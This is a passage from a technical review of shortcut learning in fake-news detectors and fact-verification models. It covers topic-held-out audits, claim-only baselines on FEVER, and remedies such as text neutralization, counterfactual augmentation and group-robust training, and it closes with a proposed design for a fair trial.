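In the full test, the detector caught about 1,246 fakes, missed 66 and wrongly flagged 531 real articles. In a matched sample, it still misses 66 fakes but wrongly flags only about 84 real articles, because the sample contains fewer real articles. F1 is then 2 × 1,246 / (2 × 1,246 + 84 + 66), or about 0.943, which is consistent with the 0.9427 reported in the audit.

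Matching therefore restores about 0.136 of the 0.184 that F1 lost. Verma attributes most of the collapse to the changed share of fakes and a badly placed threshold, the score above which the detector calls an article fake. However, the changed share would have done little damage by itself, since a detector with the error rates from the random split would still have had an F1 of about 0.97 on a test with 11.9 percent fakes. But the detector wrongly flagged 5.5 percent of real articles, up from 0.6 percent on the random split, and this increase lowers F1 much more when seven in eight articles are real than when almost half are fake.

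The audit also reports an F1 of 0.8887 at the best possible threshold, which one can find only by looking at the test labels. From this, we can estimate that about 0.02 of the loss comes from the rarity of fakes alone, 0.08 from a threshold that no longer suits the data, and the remaining 0.08 from the detector ranking articles less well.

Average precision, which needs no threshold, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Average precision also depends on the share of fakes, although Verma treats the fall as unaffected by it. A random ranking scores about 0.46 when 46 percent of the items are fake, and about 0.12 when 12 percent are. The 5.2-point fall therefore overstates how much the ranking got worse.

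ROC-AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.9995 on the random split to 0.9872 on new topics, which means the share of fake-real pairs that the detector put in the wrong order rose from about one in 2,000 to about one in 80.

Even this loss does not measure how far the detector relies on shortcuts. It could overstate that reliance, because the new topics may be harder and the audit has no matched control trained on a mix of all topics. But every real article in the test still comes from Reuters, so a rule that recognizes Reuters keeps working, and the loss could understate the reliance instead. Holding out topics removes only the part of the shortcut that differs between political and world news.

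### A stronger model does worse on new topics

Verma repeated the experiment with DistilBERT, which on a random split had an F1 of 0.9992. With topics held out, the results for the linear detector and the average over five DistilBERT runs with different random seeds were:

| Measure | Linear detector | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1 in validation | 0.9928 | 0.9999 |
| F1 in the test | 0.8067 | 0.2575 |
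| F1 at the best threshold | 0.8887 | 0.8049 |
| Prior-matched F1 | 0.9427 | 0.6858 |
| Average precision | 0.9475 | 0.8610 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9872 | 0.9457 |

In the run that the audit describes in detail, DistilBERT caught nearly every fake, but with a precision of 0.1489, it also flagged about 77 percent of the real articles. A detector that called everything fake would have an F1 of 0.21 on this test. Matching the prior doesn't help DistilBERT the way it helps the linear detector, since calling everything fake would give an F1 of 0.63 on the matched samples.

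DistilBERT ranked the articles much better than one would expect from its F1. It gave Reuters' world news high fake scores, but usually lower ones than it gave the fake articles, and the best threshold would raise F1 to about 0.80. A developer would not know to move the threshold, because the validation articles cover the same topics as the training articles, and validation F1 was close to 1 in all five runs.

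Verma infers that a more capable model exploits the shortcut more efficiently. All five DistilBERT runs had lower average precision than the best linear detector. But logistic regression, the other linear method, had an average precision of 0.9018, lower than the best DistilBERT run at 0.9232. The gap between the two linear methods is about half the gap between the better one and the DistilBERT average. On prior-matched F1, however, logistic regression scored 0.9100 and DistilBERT 0.6858. Verma trained this one network for two passes through the data, without tuning, and acknowledges that larger models may behave differently.

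DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits, but the linear detectors did not. Verma argues that this can only have helped DistilBERT, but it could also have hurt on new topics, because punctuation is part of a publisher's house style and gives the detector another possible shortcut.

### Later articles and another corpus

Splitting the articles by date barely lowered the linear detector's scores. Its average precision on the latest articles was 0.9964, and its prior-matched F1 was 0.9914, the same as on the random split within the margin of error. Reuters' writing style changed little over the period.

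The hardest test used a different corpus, LIAR, which consists of short political statements rated by PolitiFact. Verma grouped its six ratings into real and fake. Detectors trained on all of ISOT had a ROC-AUC between 0.54 and 0.57 on 1,267 of these statements. Random guessing would score between about 0.47 and 0.53 in 95 percent of trials, so the detectors did slightly better than chance, but not enough to be useful. All of them were less accurate than labeling every statement real, which is right 56 percent of the time.

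This result fits the view that the detectors had learned to recognize Reuters, since LIAR contains no Reuters articles. But LIAR differs from ISOT in other ways, including length. As Verma points out, its claims average 18 words, while ISOT's articles average 415, so the test changes length and source together.

LIAR is also hard for detectors trained on it. In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025), a linear classifier reached an accuracy of 0.624 and RoBERTa 0.620. The near-chance transfer therefore shows that nothing useful carried over from ISOT to these claims, but it is weaker evidence of how the detectors would do on articles from other publishers. Verma proposes testing them on NELA, which has full articles. That would still change more than the publisher, because datasets such as ISOT and NELA differ in both content and labelling policy, as Kishi, Arima and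 Iyatomi point out in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (2026).

### How common the problem is

Thibault and colleagues looked for similar cues on a much larger scale. They collected 75 misinformation datasets and examined the 36 that consist of claims and nine that consist of paragraphs or articles.

To test for spurious keywords, they trained a random forest to predict the label from the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, excluding stop words (very common words such as "the"). They compared its macro F1 with the score from guessing at random in proportion to the labels, which is about 50 percent. To test for dates, they did the same with the day of publication or, for tweets, the first three digits of the tweet's ID, which encode the posting time.

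Not every dataset has the text or dates that these tests need. The published results are:

| Test | Claim datasets tested | Flagged | Paragraph datasets tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 26 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Time | 15 | 4 or 7 | 4 | 3 |

The paper's text lists four claim datasets with time cues. Its summary table marks three more, but their scores are only about 62 percent. Among the claim datasets, time cues are strongest in Twitter16, where the date digits alone give a score of 95.9 percent. GPT-4, which was not trained on the dataset and had to judge the claims themselves, scored 55.8 percent there without web search.

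ISOT failed both tests, with scores of 91.8 percent from keywords and 87.7 percent from dates. The second score comes from a random forest that sees only the date, so it shows that the date could serve as a shortcut. It doesn't contradict Verma's harmless time split, which shows that detectors reading the text don't depend on the date. Verma also left out periods with articles of only one class, where the date alone determines the label.

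A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the test can miss cues. FEVER, a dataset of claims about facts in Wikipedia, passed with a keyword score of 41.3 percent, although earlier research had found strong verbal cues in it. The test uses only forty words, and many short claims contain none of them. It also drops stop words, which usually include "did" and "not", so it probably misses "did not", the strongest cue in FEVER.

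Thibault and colleagues also asked whether the claims contain enough information for anyone to judge them. Eight people annotated 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. In 24 of the datasets, including LIAR, more than a quarter of the claims may be impossible to assess even with a web search. On these datasets, a detector may score a few points higher than another only because it uses a more predictive shortcut.

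Low scores can also be misleading. When a GPT-4 system with web search disagreed with the labels of LIAR-New, a more recent set of PolitiFact claims, two experts found its reasoning valid in 55 of 100 cases. In one case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it appeared in a fake video, but the dataset's text didn't mention the video.

### Hiding the evidence from a fact-checker

Fact-verification systems receive a claim and a passage of evidence, and decide whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The counterpart of Verma's subject-only detector is a partial-input baseline, which is trained on one part of the input that shouldn't be enough by itself. If a baseline trained only on claims scores well, the claims contain cues to the label.

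In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims in FEVER without the evidence. It was right 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for always giving the same answer. This was only 8 points behind NSMN, a leading system that read the evidence.

To find the cues, they ranked each phrase w for each label l by

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) ),

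which is high only for phrases that are both common and closely tied to the label. At the top of the list for "refutes" was "did not": 83 percent of the training claims that contain it have that label. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" were also near the top. FEVER's annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, and they often did so by adding a negation.

Some claims are also easy to judge from general knowledge. Schuster and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helped a simpler claim-only model. The model scored 57.3 percent with word representations that carry some knowledge of the world and 54.1 percent with random ones, so knowledge explained little of its success.

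They then built a test in which the claim alone says nothing about the label. For each original claim and passage, they wrote a second claim and passage that have the same relation to each other but state the opposite fact. Crossing the two pairs gives four combinations, as in this example from the dataset:

| Claim | Passage: Aristotle lived in Athens | Invented passage: he never went there |
|---|---|---|
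| "Aristotle spent time in Athens." | Supports | Refutes |
| "Aristotle did not visit Athens." | Refutes | Supports |

The symmetric test set has 956 pairs of a claim and a passage. Each claim and each passage appears once with each label, so a detector that reads only the claim or only the passage is right half the time. If we describe the set the way we describe a re-split dataset, all four cells hold the same number of pairs and q = 0.5 for every phrase. Two people checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with 94 percent of the labels.

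NSMN's accuracy was 81.8 percent on ordinary FEVER pairs and 58.7 percent on the new ones. BERT, now reading both claim and evidence, dropped from 86.2 to 58.3 percent. *Learning from others' mistakes*, a later study, found nearly the same fall for BERT, from 85.6 to 55.1 percent.

These scores are probably a little better than they look, because the results table covers only the generated pairs. Leaving out the 239 original pairs upsets the balance, since each original claim then appears only with the opposite of its original label. A detector that ignored the evidence but labelled all the original pairs correctly would score about 33 percent on the generated pairs, compared with 50 percent on the full set.

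Negation is less central to the symmetric set than to FEVER. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) counted explicit negations in only 22 of the 316 claims it used from the set. Most of the others differ from their partners by a noun or a date, and a detector that looked only for negation had a ROC-AUC of 0.543. The paper also warns that cross-validation on such data usually puts one claim in the training data and its near-identical partner, with the opposite label, in the test data. This reverses the balanced test for a detector that relies on wording, because wording it learned to associate with one label now appears with the other.

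### What a partial-input score can show

A high claim-only score shows that a shortcut is available, but a detector with access to the evidence may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on natural language inference. They chose examples that a partial-input baseline had labelled correctly, then edited the context so that the right answer changed. Models given the full input often followed the edited context despite the strong cue in the unedited part.

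A low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a model given only the hypothesis misclassified some SNLI examples, but classified them correctly when it was also given the last noun of the premise. In one example, the hypothesis was that a boy was crying, and the noun was "camera". People in the training data who face a camera are usually smiling, so "crying" and "camera" together predicted the label, although neither word did alone.

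The evidence can also leak the label. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2021) compared models that read the claim, the evidence or both, and most often got the best results from the evidence alone. On two other datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) found that RoBERTa did better with the claim alone than with both. On FEVER, RoBERTa needed the evidence, but still classified 79 percent of the supported and refuted claims correctly without it.

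More recent work has applied the same check to other kinds of data. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that models trained only on the claims in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims in which people wrote the negated claims, score well above chance. When the training claims were generated automatically, the scores were close to chance. For posts that combine text and images, *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) notes that a text-only method can beat one that also uses the image on the COSMOS benchmark.

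Claim-only scores are harder to interpret for large language models, because a model may have learned the answer in training. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that every model it tested beat chance on three datasets without any evidence. Adding the correct evidence raised accuracy by up to 20 points on one of them, FEVEROUS. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 without retrieval averaged 84.0 out of 100 across nine datasets, measured by area under the precision-recall curve. Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, averaged 76.5 on the same measure with retrieved documents.

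Nobody trained these prompted models on these datasets, so their success is weak evidence that the claims contain artefacts. It may still come partly from a general tendency to judge negated statements false. The symmetric design controls for both this tendency and prior knowledge, because the correct label depends on the passage supplied, even if the passage is untrue. Having learned that Aristotle lived in Athens therefore doesn't help a model. A model that relies on such facts over a conflicting passage will fail for a reason unrelated to surface features.

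One way to test whether a model uses the evidence it is given or answers from memory is to remove the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) compares a model's internal state as evidence is removed with its state when it gets only the claim. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, the states stayed close to those of a model answering from memory, even after training meant to prevent this.

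A model can read the evidence and still check only part of the claim. *When Verification Fails* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks can't distinguish models that check every condition in a claim from models that check only the most prominent one. Distinguishing them requires claims whose most prominent condition agrees with the evidence while a less prominent one does not.

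## Remedies, judged on the same kinds of split

Researchers have tried to stop detectors from learning shortcuts by changing the texts, the training data, the training objective, or the information a detector receives.

These remedies can be judged against the earlier worked example, in which an ordinary detector scores 90 percent in validation and 10 percent in the reversed test. A remedy that removed all trace of tone and left the content intact would score 75 percent in both. It would lose 15 points on ordinary data, but those points came from the shortcut. A loss on ordinary data is therefore a defect only if the detector scores below a control trained on balanced cells.

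### Rewriting every text before the detector reads it

Wan and colleagues propose SMF (Shortcut Mitigation Framework), in which a language model rewrites every text before training and again before use. In one version, the model paraphrases the text. In the second, it summarizes the facts, with instructions to leave out sentiment and anything else that doesn't bear on them. In the third, it is prompted for an emotionally neutral text with the same content.

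They tested SMF on the texts with planted properties, so a model rewrote each text once to plant a property and again to remove it. BERT's average accuracy over the 16 datasets, in percent, was:

| Planted property | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 17.3 | 38.8 | 44.1 | 29.9 |
| Sentiment | 9.1 | 14.7 | 40.0 | 34.9 |
| Tone | 8.8 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
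| Word choice | 7.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| Author's age | 73.4 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Author's gender | 74.3 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

Wan and colleagues report improvements of up to 838.4 percent, a figure that is so high largely because the starting score was low. DISC, one of the debiasing detectors, made that gain by rising from 6.8 to 63.9 percent when word choice was planted. Summaries improved BERT's score by 340.7 percent when sentiment was planted, but BERT still did worse than guessing. Even BERT's best result, 63.4 percent, is about 15 points below the 78.1 percent it scored on the original texts.

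If sentiment is only partly removed, the shortcut can still be the best rule. Suppose a detector can tell from a neutralized text whether the original was positive or negative, and is right 85 percent of the time. Sentiment is paired with the label in every training text, so this trace also predicts the label 85 percent of the time. That is higher than BERT's 78 percent accuracy on the original texts, and a detector that relies on the trace will be wrong on 85 percent of the reversed test.

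Wan and colleagues' own examples contain such traces. They include summaries of a positive and a negative version of one text about young men cleaning up after a riot. The men are "involved in restoring order" in the summary of the positive version, but "forced to clean up" in the summary of the negative one.

Paraphrasing worked best against word choice, probably because the paraphrasing model replaced plain and rare words alike with its own usual vocabulary. It did little against sentiment, where the score was 14.7 percent, because a faithful paraphrase of an angry text is still angry. A remedy's success against one shortcut therefore doesn't show that it will work against another. The similarity between rewritten versions doesn't show which remedy to pick either. Summaries made the simple and complex versions of a text more alike than paraphrases did (0.776 versus 0.750), but BERT scored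 18 points lower with summaries.

The age and gender rows give an idea of how much the remedy itself lowers performance, because the planted versions there were almost identical and left no effective shortcut to remove. The reported losses across the five trained detectors range from 0.4 to 5.1 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that the extra rewriting subtly changes whether a text is true. It may also drop details that helped the detectors. A language model had already processed these texts once, so the loss on human-written news could be different.

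DeBERTa did better on AntiVax, a dataset of vaccine tweets, with two rewrites combined than with either alone. On tweets with planted sentiment, it scored 44.8 percent after neutral rewriting, 58.0 percent after summarizing and 69.2 percent after both, compared with 93.0 percent on the original tweets.

Tahmasebi and colleagues use a similar method, AdSent, against changes of sentiment. They use a language model to neutralize the sentiment of the training articles, then fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B to label the neutralized versions. AdSent also neutralizes each new article before classifying it. On the neutral versions of the PolitiFact test articles, AdSent had a macro F1 of 87.8, compared with 83.0 for SheepDog, the detector built to withstand changes of style. On GossipCop, AdSent scored 78.3 and SheepDog 39.6.

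This comparison favors AdSent, which was trained on neutralized articles, while SheepDog was not. AdSent also starts from Llama, a much larger model than SheepDog's RoBERTa. A version of Llama fine-tuned on the unaltered articles would show how much of AdSent's advantage comes from neutralizing, but Tahmasebi and colleagues don't include one. They also don't score AdSent on their reversed-sentiment test.

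AdSent's results on a different kind of change are more persuasive. On PolitiFact articles rewritten in the styles of particular newspapers and broadcasters, AdSent scored between 84.4 and 87.7, and SheepDog between 79.9 and 82.4. AdSent had not trained on these styles. Both scored 89.9 on the original articles, so the neutralizing did not visibly lower AdSent's score compared with SheepDog's. But the test has only 90 articles, so a lead of 4 or 5 points amounts to about four articles.

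### Adding counterexamples to the training data

A developer can add the missing combinations of label and surface feature to the training set without changing the test texts. SheepDog does this for style by training RoBERTa on the original articles and restyled versions that keep their labels, so style becomes a less reliable guide to the label during training.

SheepDog protects only partly against restyling. In Tahmasebi and colleagues' tests, restyling lowered its F1 on PolitiFact by 7.5 to 10 points, while plain RoBERTa had lost 11 points in Wu, Guo and Hooi's similar test. The protection also carried over unevenly to changes of sentiment, since SheepDog failed on neutralized GossipCop articles.

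Zheng and colleagues tried counterexamples on social bots at three levels. DeepSeek, a language model, rewrote tweets to change one attribute, such as sentiment, with as few altered words as possible. The researchers then used the original and rewritten tweets as follows:

- **Text level:** each user has five tweets, and either version of each can go into the training set, which gives 32 combinations. The method picks the one with the lowest bias score |exp(R_pos) − exp(R_neg)| / exp(R_neu), where the R values are the shares of positive, negative and neutral tweets.
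- **Dataset level:** half the users in each class keep their original tweets, and the other half get the rewritten ones.
- **Model level:** RoBERTa trains on more than 200,000 pairs of original and rewritten tweets. The objective rewards it for giving both versions of a tweet related internal representations, while keeping the similarities between different tweets roughly as they were.

Averaging their RoBERTa results over three datasets and four indicators gives the following accuracies:

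| Training | Reversed test (%) | Uncorrelated test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paired data, no remedy | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| CIGA (a debiasing method for graphs) | 43.4 | 68.5 |
| Text level | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| Dataset level | 65.3 | 76.5 |
| Model level | 68.1 | 78.3 |
| Balanced control | 84.8 | 84.9 |

The model-level method recovers a little over half of the performance lost to the shortcut on either test. This is a more useful summary than Zheng and colleagues' average relative improvement of 56 percent, which depends heavily on one dataset. On the reversed tests of Twibot-20, the starting scores were so low that modest gains produced huge relative improvements. With sentiment, for instance, accuracy rose from 5.1 to 41.5 percent, a relative gain of 715 percent that still leaves the detector worse than guessing. These tests make up a sixth of the comparisons for the text-based detector but account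 for about 70 percent of its total improvement. Without them, its average improvement is about 20 percent.

These methods sometimes lowered accuracy. When the planted shortcut was human values on Cresci-2015, accuracy on the reversed test fell from 65.9 percent to 63.3 percent with the dataset-level method and 61.5 percent with the model-level method.

If every rewrite had worked, the dataset-level method would have removed the pairing altogether, and the detector should have come close to the control. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could not always change a tweet as intended. The instructions may cause another problem, because they specify whether the user is a bot and require the model to preserve the signs of that. If the model exaggerated those signs, it would introduce a new shortcut.

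### Changing what training rewards

Other remedies leave the texts unchanged and try to make the detector rely on the right features. Wan and colleagues chose the debiasing detectors DISC, CATCH and CMTR to represent this approach. Planting sentiment, tone or word choice lowered the detectors' accuracy by 78 to 91 percent relative to the original texts, and general rewriting lowered it by 70 to 81 percent.

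CMTR is a method of changing the text, since it classifies summaries. It scored 10.7 percent under planted sentiment, while BERT with SMF's summaries scored 40.0 percent. Summarizing alone is evidently not enough. SMF's instruction to leave out sentiment may explain the difference, but the two methods also summarize with different models.

Wan and colleagues conclude that changing the detector is not enough and that developers should change the data. But their test was almost certain to produce this result, because labels and surface features were perfectly paired in training. SMF uses the outside knowledge that sentiment is irrelevant. A fair comparison would include some training examples that break the pairing, as real datasets usually do.

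**Subtracting a known bias.** Names become a shortcut when most training stories about a particular person happen to be fake, a pattern that may not hold in later news. To address this, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, model the contribution of names separately. During training, they combine a prediction based on the names alone with one based on the whole text. In use, the detector drops the names-only prediction.

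The worked example shows why this can help. If names agree with the label 90 percent of the time and content agrees 75 percent of the time, the best combined prediction has log-odds of ± ln 9 ± ln 3. When a separate names model supplies the ± ln 9, the text model has to learn only the ± ln 3 from content. Removing the names model then leaves a detector that is right 75 percent of the time, whichever label the names are associated with. But if names predicted every training label, the names model could fit the data alone and leave the text model nothing to learn.

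Splitting the data by date tests this correction only if the link between names and labels changes over time. On NELA, where the same publishers appear in every period, splitting by date made little difference. The correction also requires developers to decide in advance that names are the problem. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025) extend the diagnosis to images in *Graphing the Truth*. They argue that collecting news from the same communities links labels to the people and things named in the text and to those shown in the pictures.

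**Protecting the worst group.** Group-robust training, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to Waterbirds, replaces the average error with the error in the worst group. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g, the method looks for the θ that minimizes

max over g of L_g(θ).

The groups here would be the four cells, one for each combination of tone and truth. With p = 0.9, the rule "angry means fake" has an average error of 10 percent, but it is wrong about every text in the two conflicting cells. A rule based on content has an error of 25 percent in each cell. Ordinary training leads to the tone rule because it minimizes average error. Group-robust training minimizes the error in the worst cell, which leads to the content rule instead.

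The method needs enough conflicting texts, and they must be identified as such. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that every training and validation example must have a group label. It adds that a low training loss in a small group doesn't guarantee accuracy on new members of that group, so the resulting model can be as biased as one trained the ordinary way. As with Waterbirds, the problem is memorization. A network that fits all its training examples has almost no loss in any group, so the method has nothing left to correct.

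*AGRO* (2022) does not require the groups to be named. A second model searches for sets of examples on which the classifier makes many errors, and training then focuses on those sets. The gains are limited when the test data differ greatly from the training data, as they would in a full reversal.

*Equal Truth* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a rumor detection method with a related aim. The method first divides the data automatically into groups that a detector may be treating unfairly, for instance because the posts come from different platforms or cover different subjects. It then learns features meant to work equally well across these groups, and Chen and colleagues report that these features can also correct errors in existing detectors. But equal accuracy across platforms is a different goal from removing a shortcut. If angry posts were mostly fake on every platform in the training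 data, the rule "angry means fake" would treat the platforms equally and still fail on calm fakes.

**Invariant risk minimization**, Arjovsky and colleagues' method for Colored MNIST, tries to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every training setting. In *Invariant Subgraphs for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection via Causal Disentanglement*, Gong, Sinnott and colleagues tried it on two rumor detectors, RoBERTa and PLAN. PLAN is a network that reads a post together with its replies. They trained the detectors on posts from Twitter or the Chinese platform Weibo and tested them on three other collections, two of them about Covid-19.

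The method raised accuracy in seven of the 12 comparisons and lowered it in five. One of the gains is misleading. When RoBERTa was trained on Weibo posts, its accuracy on Pheme rose from 54.4 to 61.7 percent, but its F1 for fakes fell from 0.401 to 0.152. These figures imply that the posts it correctly flagged as fake fell from about 15 to 3 percent of the test set.

Gong and colleagues' own method, CSDA, works on the graph of a post and its replies. They assume that whether a post is true affects how people respond to it, and that some responses also depend on the topic, event or platform. A network scores each post and link by how likely it is to belong to the part of the graph that stays the same across topics. The scores divide the graph into an invariant part and a biased part, each with its own encoder and classifier.

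Several training objectives are meant to keep the two parts separate. One makes the invariant parts more similar across graphs with the same label. Another shuffles the biased parts among graphs, along with their labels, so that the biased classifier has to rely on the biased part. After training, only the invariant classifier makes predictions.

The accuracies on held-out collections were:

| Trained on | Tested on | CSDA (%) | Best other model (%) |
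|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Twitter-COVID19 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| Twitter | Weibo-COVID19 | 70.1 | 67.2 |
| Twitter | Pheme | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| Weibo | Twitter-COVID19 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Weibo | Weibo-COVID19 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Weibo | Pheme | 67.1 | 62.6 |

CSDA did best every time, and the runner-up varied, which counts in its favor. Gong and colleagues describe absolute gains of 1.23 to 12.23 percent, but these figures match relative gains. The largest absolute lead in the table is 7.6 points.

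They also report that CSDA's lead over RoBERTa with invariant risk minimization on Twitter-COVID19 is statistically significant. Over five random seeds, the two scored 71.3 ± 3.2 and 70.3 ± 4.2 percent. A test for independent runs would show no clear difference. Only a test that paired the runs by seed could show one, and the two models' scores would have to rise and fall together across seeds.

A case study is meant to show that CSDA picks out replies with factual reasoning, but the scores don't support this well. Among the replies to one false post about the Covid-19 death rate, one that promotes travel health cards scores 0.514, higher than the 0.393 for one that cites South Korea's testing. The method divides the graph into two parts, but nothing guarantees that the part it calls invariant is free of shortcuts.

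The shape of the reply graph may also be a shortcut. Gong and colleagues found that models trained on deep, narrow reply trees, about four levels deep with nine posts per level, did badly on shallow ones with about 19 posts per level, a pattern common in misinformation about Covid-19. A detector that stops relying on words can therefore come to rely on how conversations in its training data happened to branch.

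### Giving the detector more to go on

A detector given only one post may have to rely on surface features. Wu and Hooi's Publisher Style Aggregation also uses the publisher's other posts. It learns from them how the publisher writes and how truthful the publisher tends to be, and combines this with the post being classified.

Wu and Hooi designed this remedy for new events, where keywords stop helping but many publishers are the same. Their test is lenient toward it because a detector can learn that a publisher's posts are usually true and apply that to the next event if the publisher appears on both sides of the split. The publisher's reputation then replaces the event as the shortcut. Whether that is acceptable depends on how a shortcut is defined. Wu and Hooi regard a publisher's record as fair evidence, and it may remain useful for years. But a detector that relies on it rejects accurate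 reports from publishers with bad records, accepts false ones from publishers with good records, and has little information about new accounts. A split that held out both events and publishers would show how much of the gain comes from recognizing individual publishers.

Retrieved evidence goes further, because it gives the detector information about whether the claim is true. Gong and colleagues compared two systems that search for evidence, DELL and FIRE, with detectors that learned from 80 labelled posts about Covid-19. The two systems did fairly well on Weibo-COVID19, where FIRE was right 89.1 percent of the time and DELL 80.0 percent, compared with 92.2 percent for CSDA. They did much worse on Twitter-COVID19, where FIRE was right 48.2 percent of the time and DELL 44.6 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for CSDA.

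The comparison can't show why, because it varies neither the evidence nor any surface feature. Retrieval can also introduce shortcuts. A search may return the fact-check that supplied the dataset's label, so the system only has to find the verdict. It may also return pages from publishers the language model already treats as reliable or unreliable, which makes reputation available as a shortcut again. Even with good evidence, a detector can still rely on the claim's wording, as BERT did on FEVER. The symmetric test built for FEVER would detect this last failure.

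### What a fair trial would include

Most of these remedies require someone to name the shortcut first. AdSent neutralizes sentiment because its designers suspected sentiment, and Zheng and colleagues rewrote the attributes they had used to build the reversed tests. Success then shows that a method can remove a known shortcut, which is useful but easier than protecting a detector against an unknown one. *AGRO* and CSDA don't require the shortcut to be named, but they rely on assumptions about what the groups or the invariant part will look like.

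Researchers can use knowledge of the test in other ways. Gong and colleagues adapted CSDA using 80 labelled posts from the same collections on which they tested it. This is a legitimate way to prepare a detector for a new topic, but the result no longer measures how well the detector handles a topic it has never seen. Choosing the best of SMF's three versions after seeing the reversed scores would be less legitimate, and Teney and colleagues' objection to tuning on a known reversal fully applies to it. More broadly, Xiao and Mayer's *SoK* surveyed 248 well-cited papers on misinformation detection and found common errors in the design of datasets and methods.

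A trial of a remedy for sentiment could compare four detectors built on the same pretrained model and trained on the same number of texts. Two would train on the same paired data, one with the remedy and one without. A third, the placebo, would train on texts that the language model used in the remedy had rewritten without changing their sentiment, to separate the effect of removing sentiment from the effect of machine rewriting. The fourth, the control, would train on balanced cells. Running the trial with p at 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 would show whether the remedy needs conflicting examples and whether it does harm when the pairing is weak.

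The experiment would then test all four detectors on the same texts and report results for each cell. With 250 texts per cell, the standard error of each accuracy is at most about 3 percentage points. The accuracy identity can also be used to calculate from these results how much accuracy is lost on ordinary data, without retraining a detector. The remedied detector should have about the same gap as the control and about the same accuracy in every cell. Results should be averaged over several runs instead of taken from the best of five, and people should check that the labels are still correct for the rewritten texts.

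Before looking at these results, the researcher would fix every setting using a validation set with either the training mix or a different kind of shift. The same trained detectors would then be tested on publishers and topics that none of them had seen. If a remedy closed the sentiment gap but did no better than the placebo on this new material, it would have removed one shortcut, but the detector could still rely on others.
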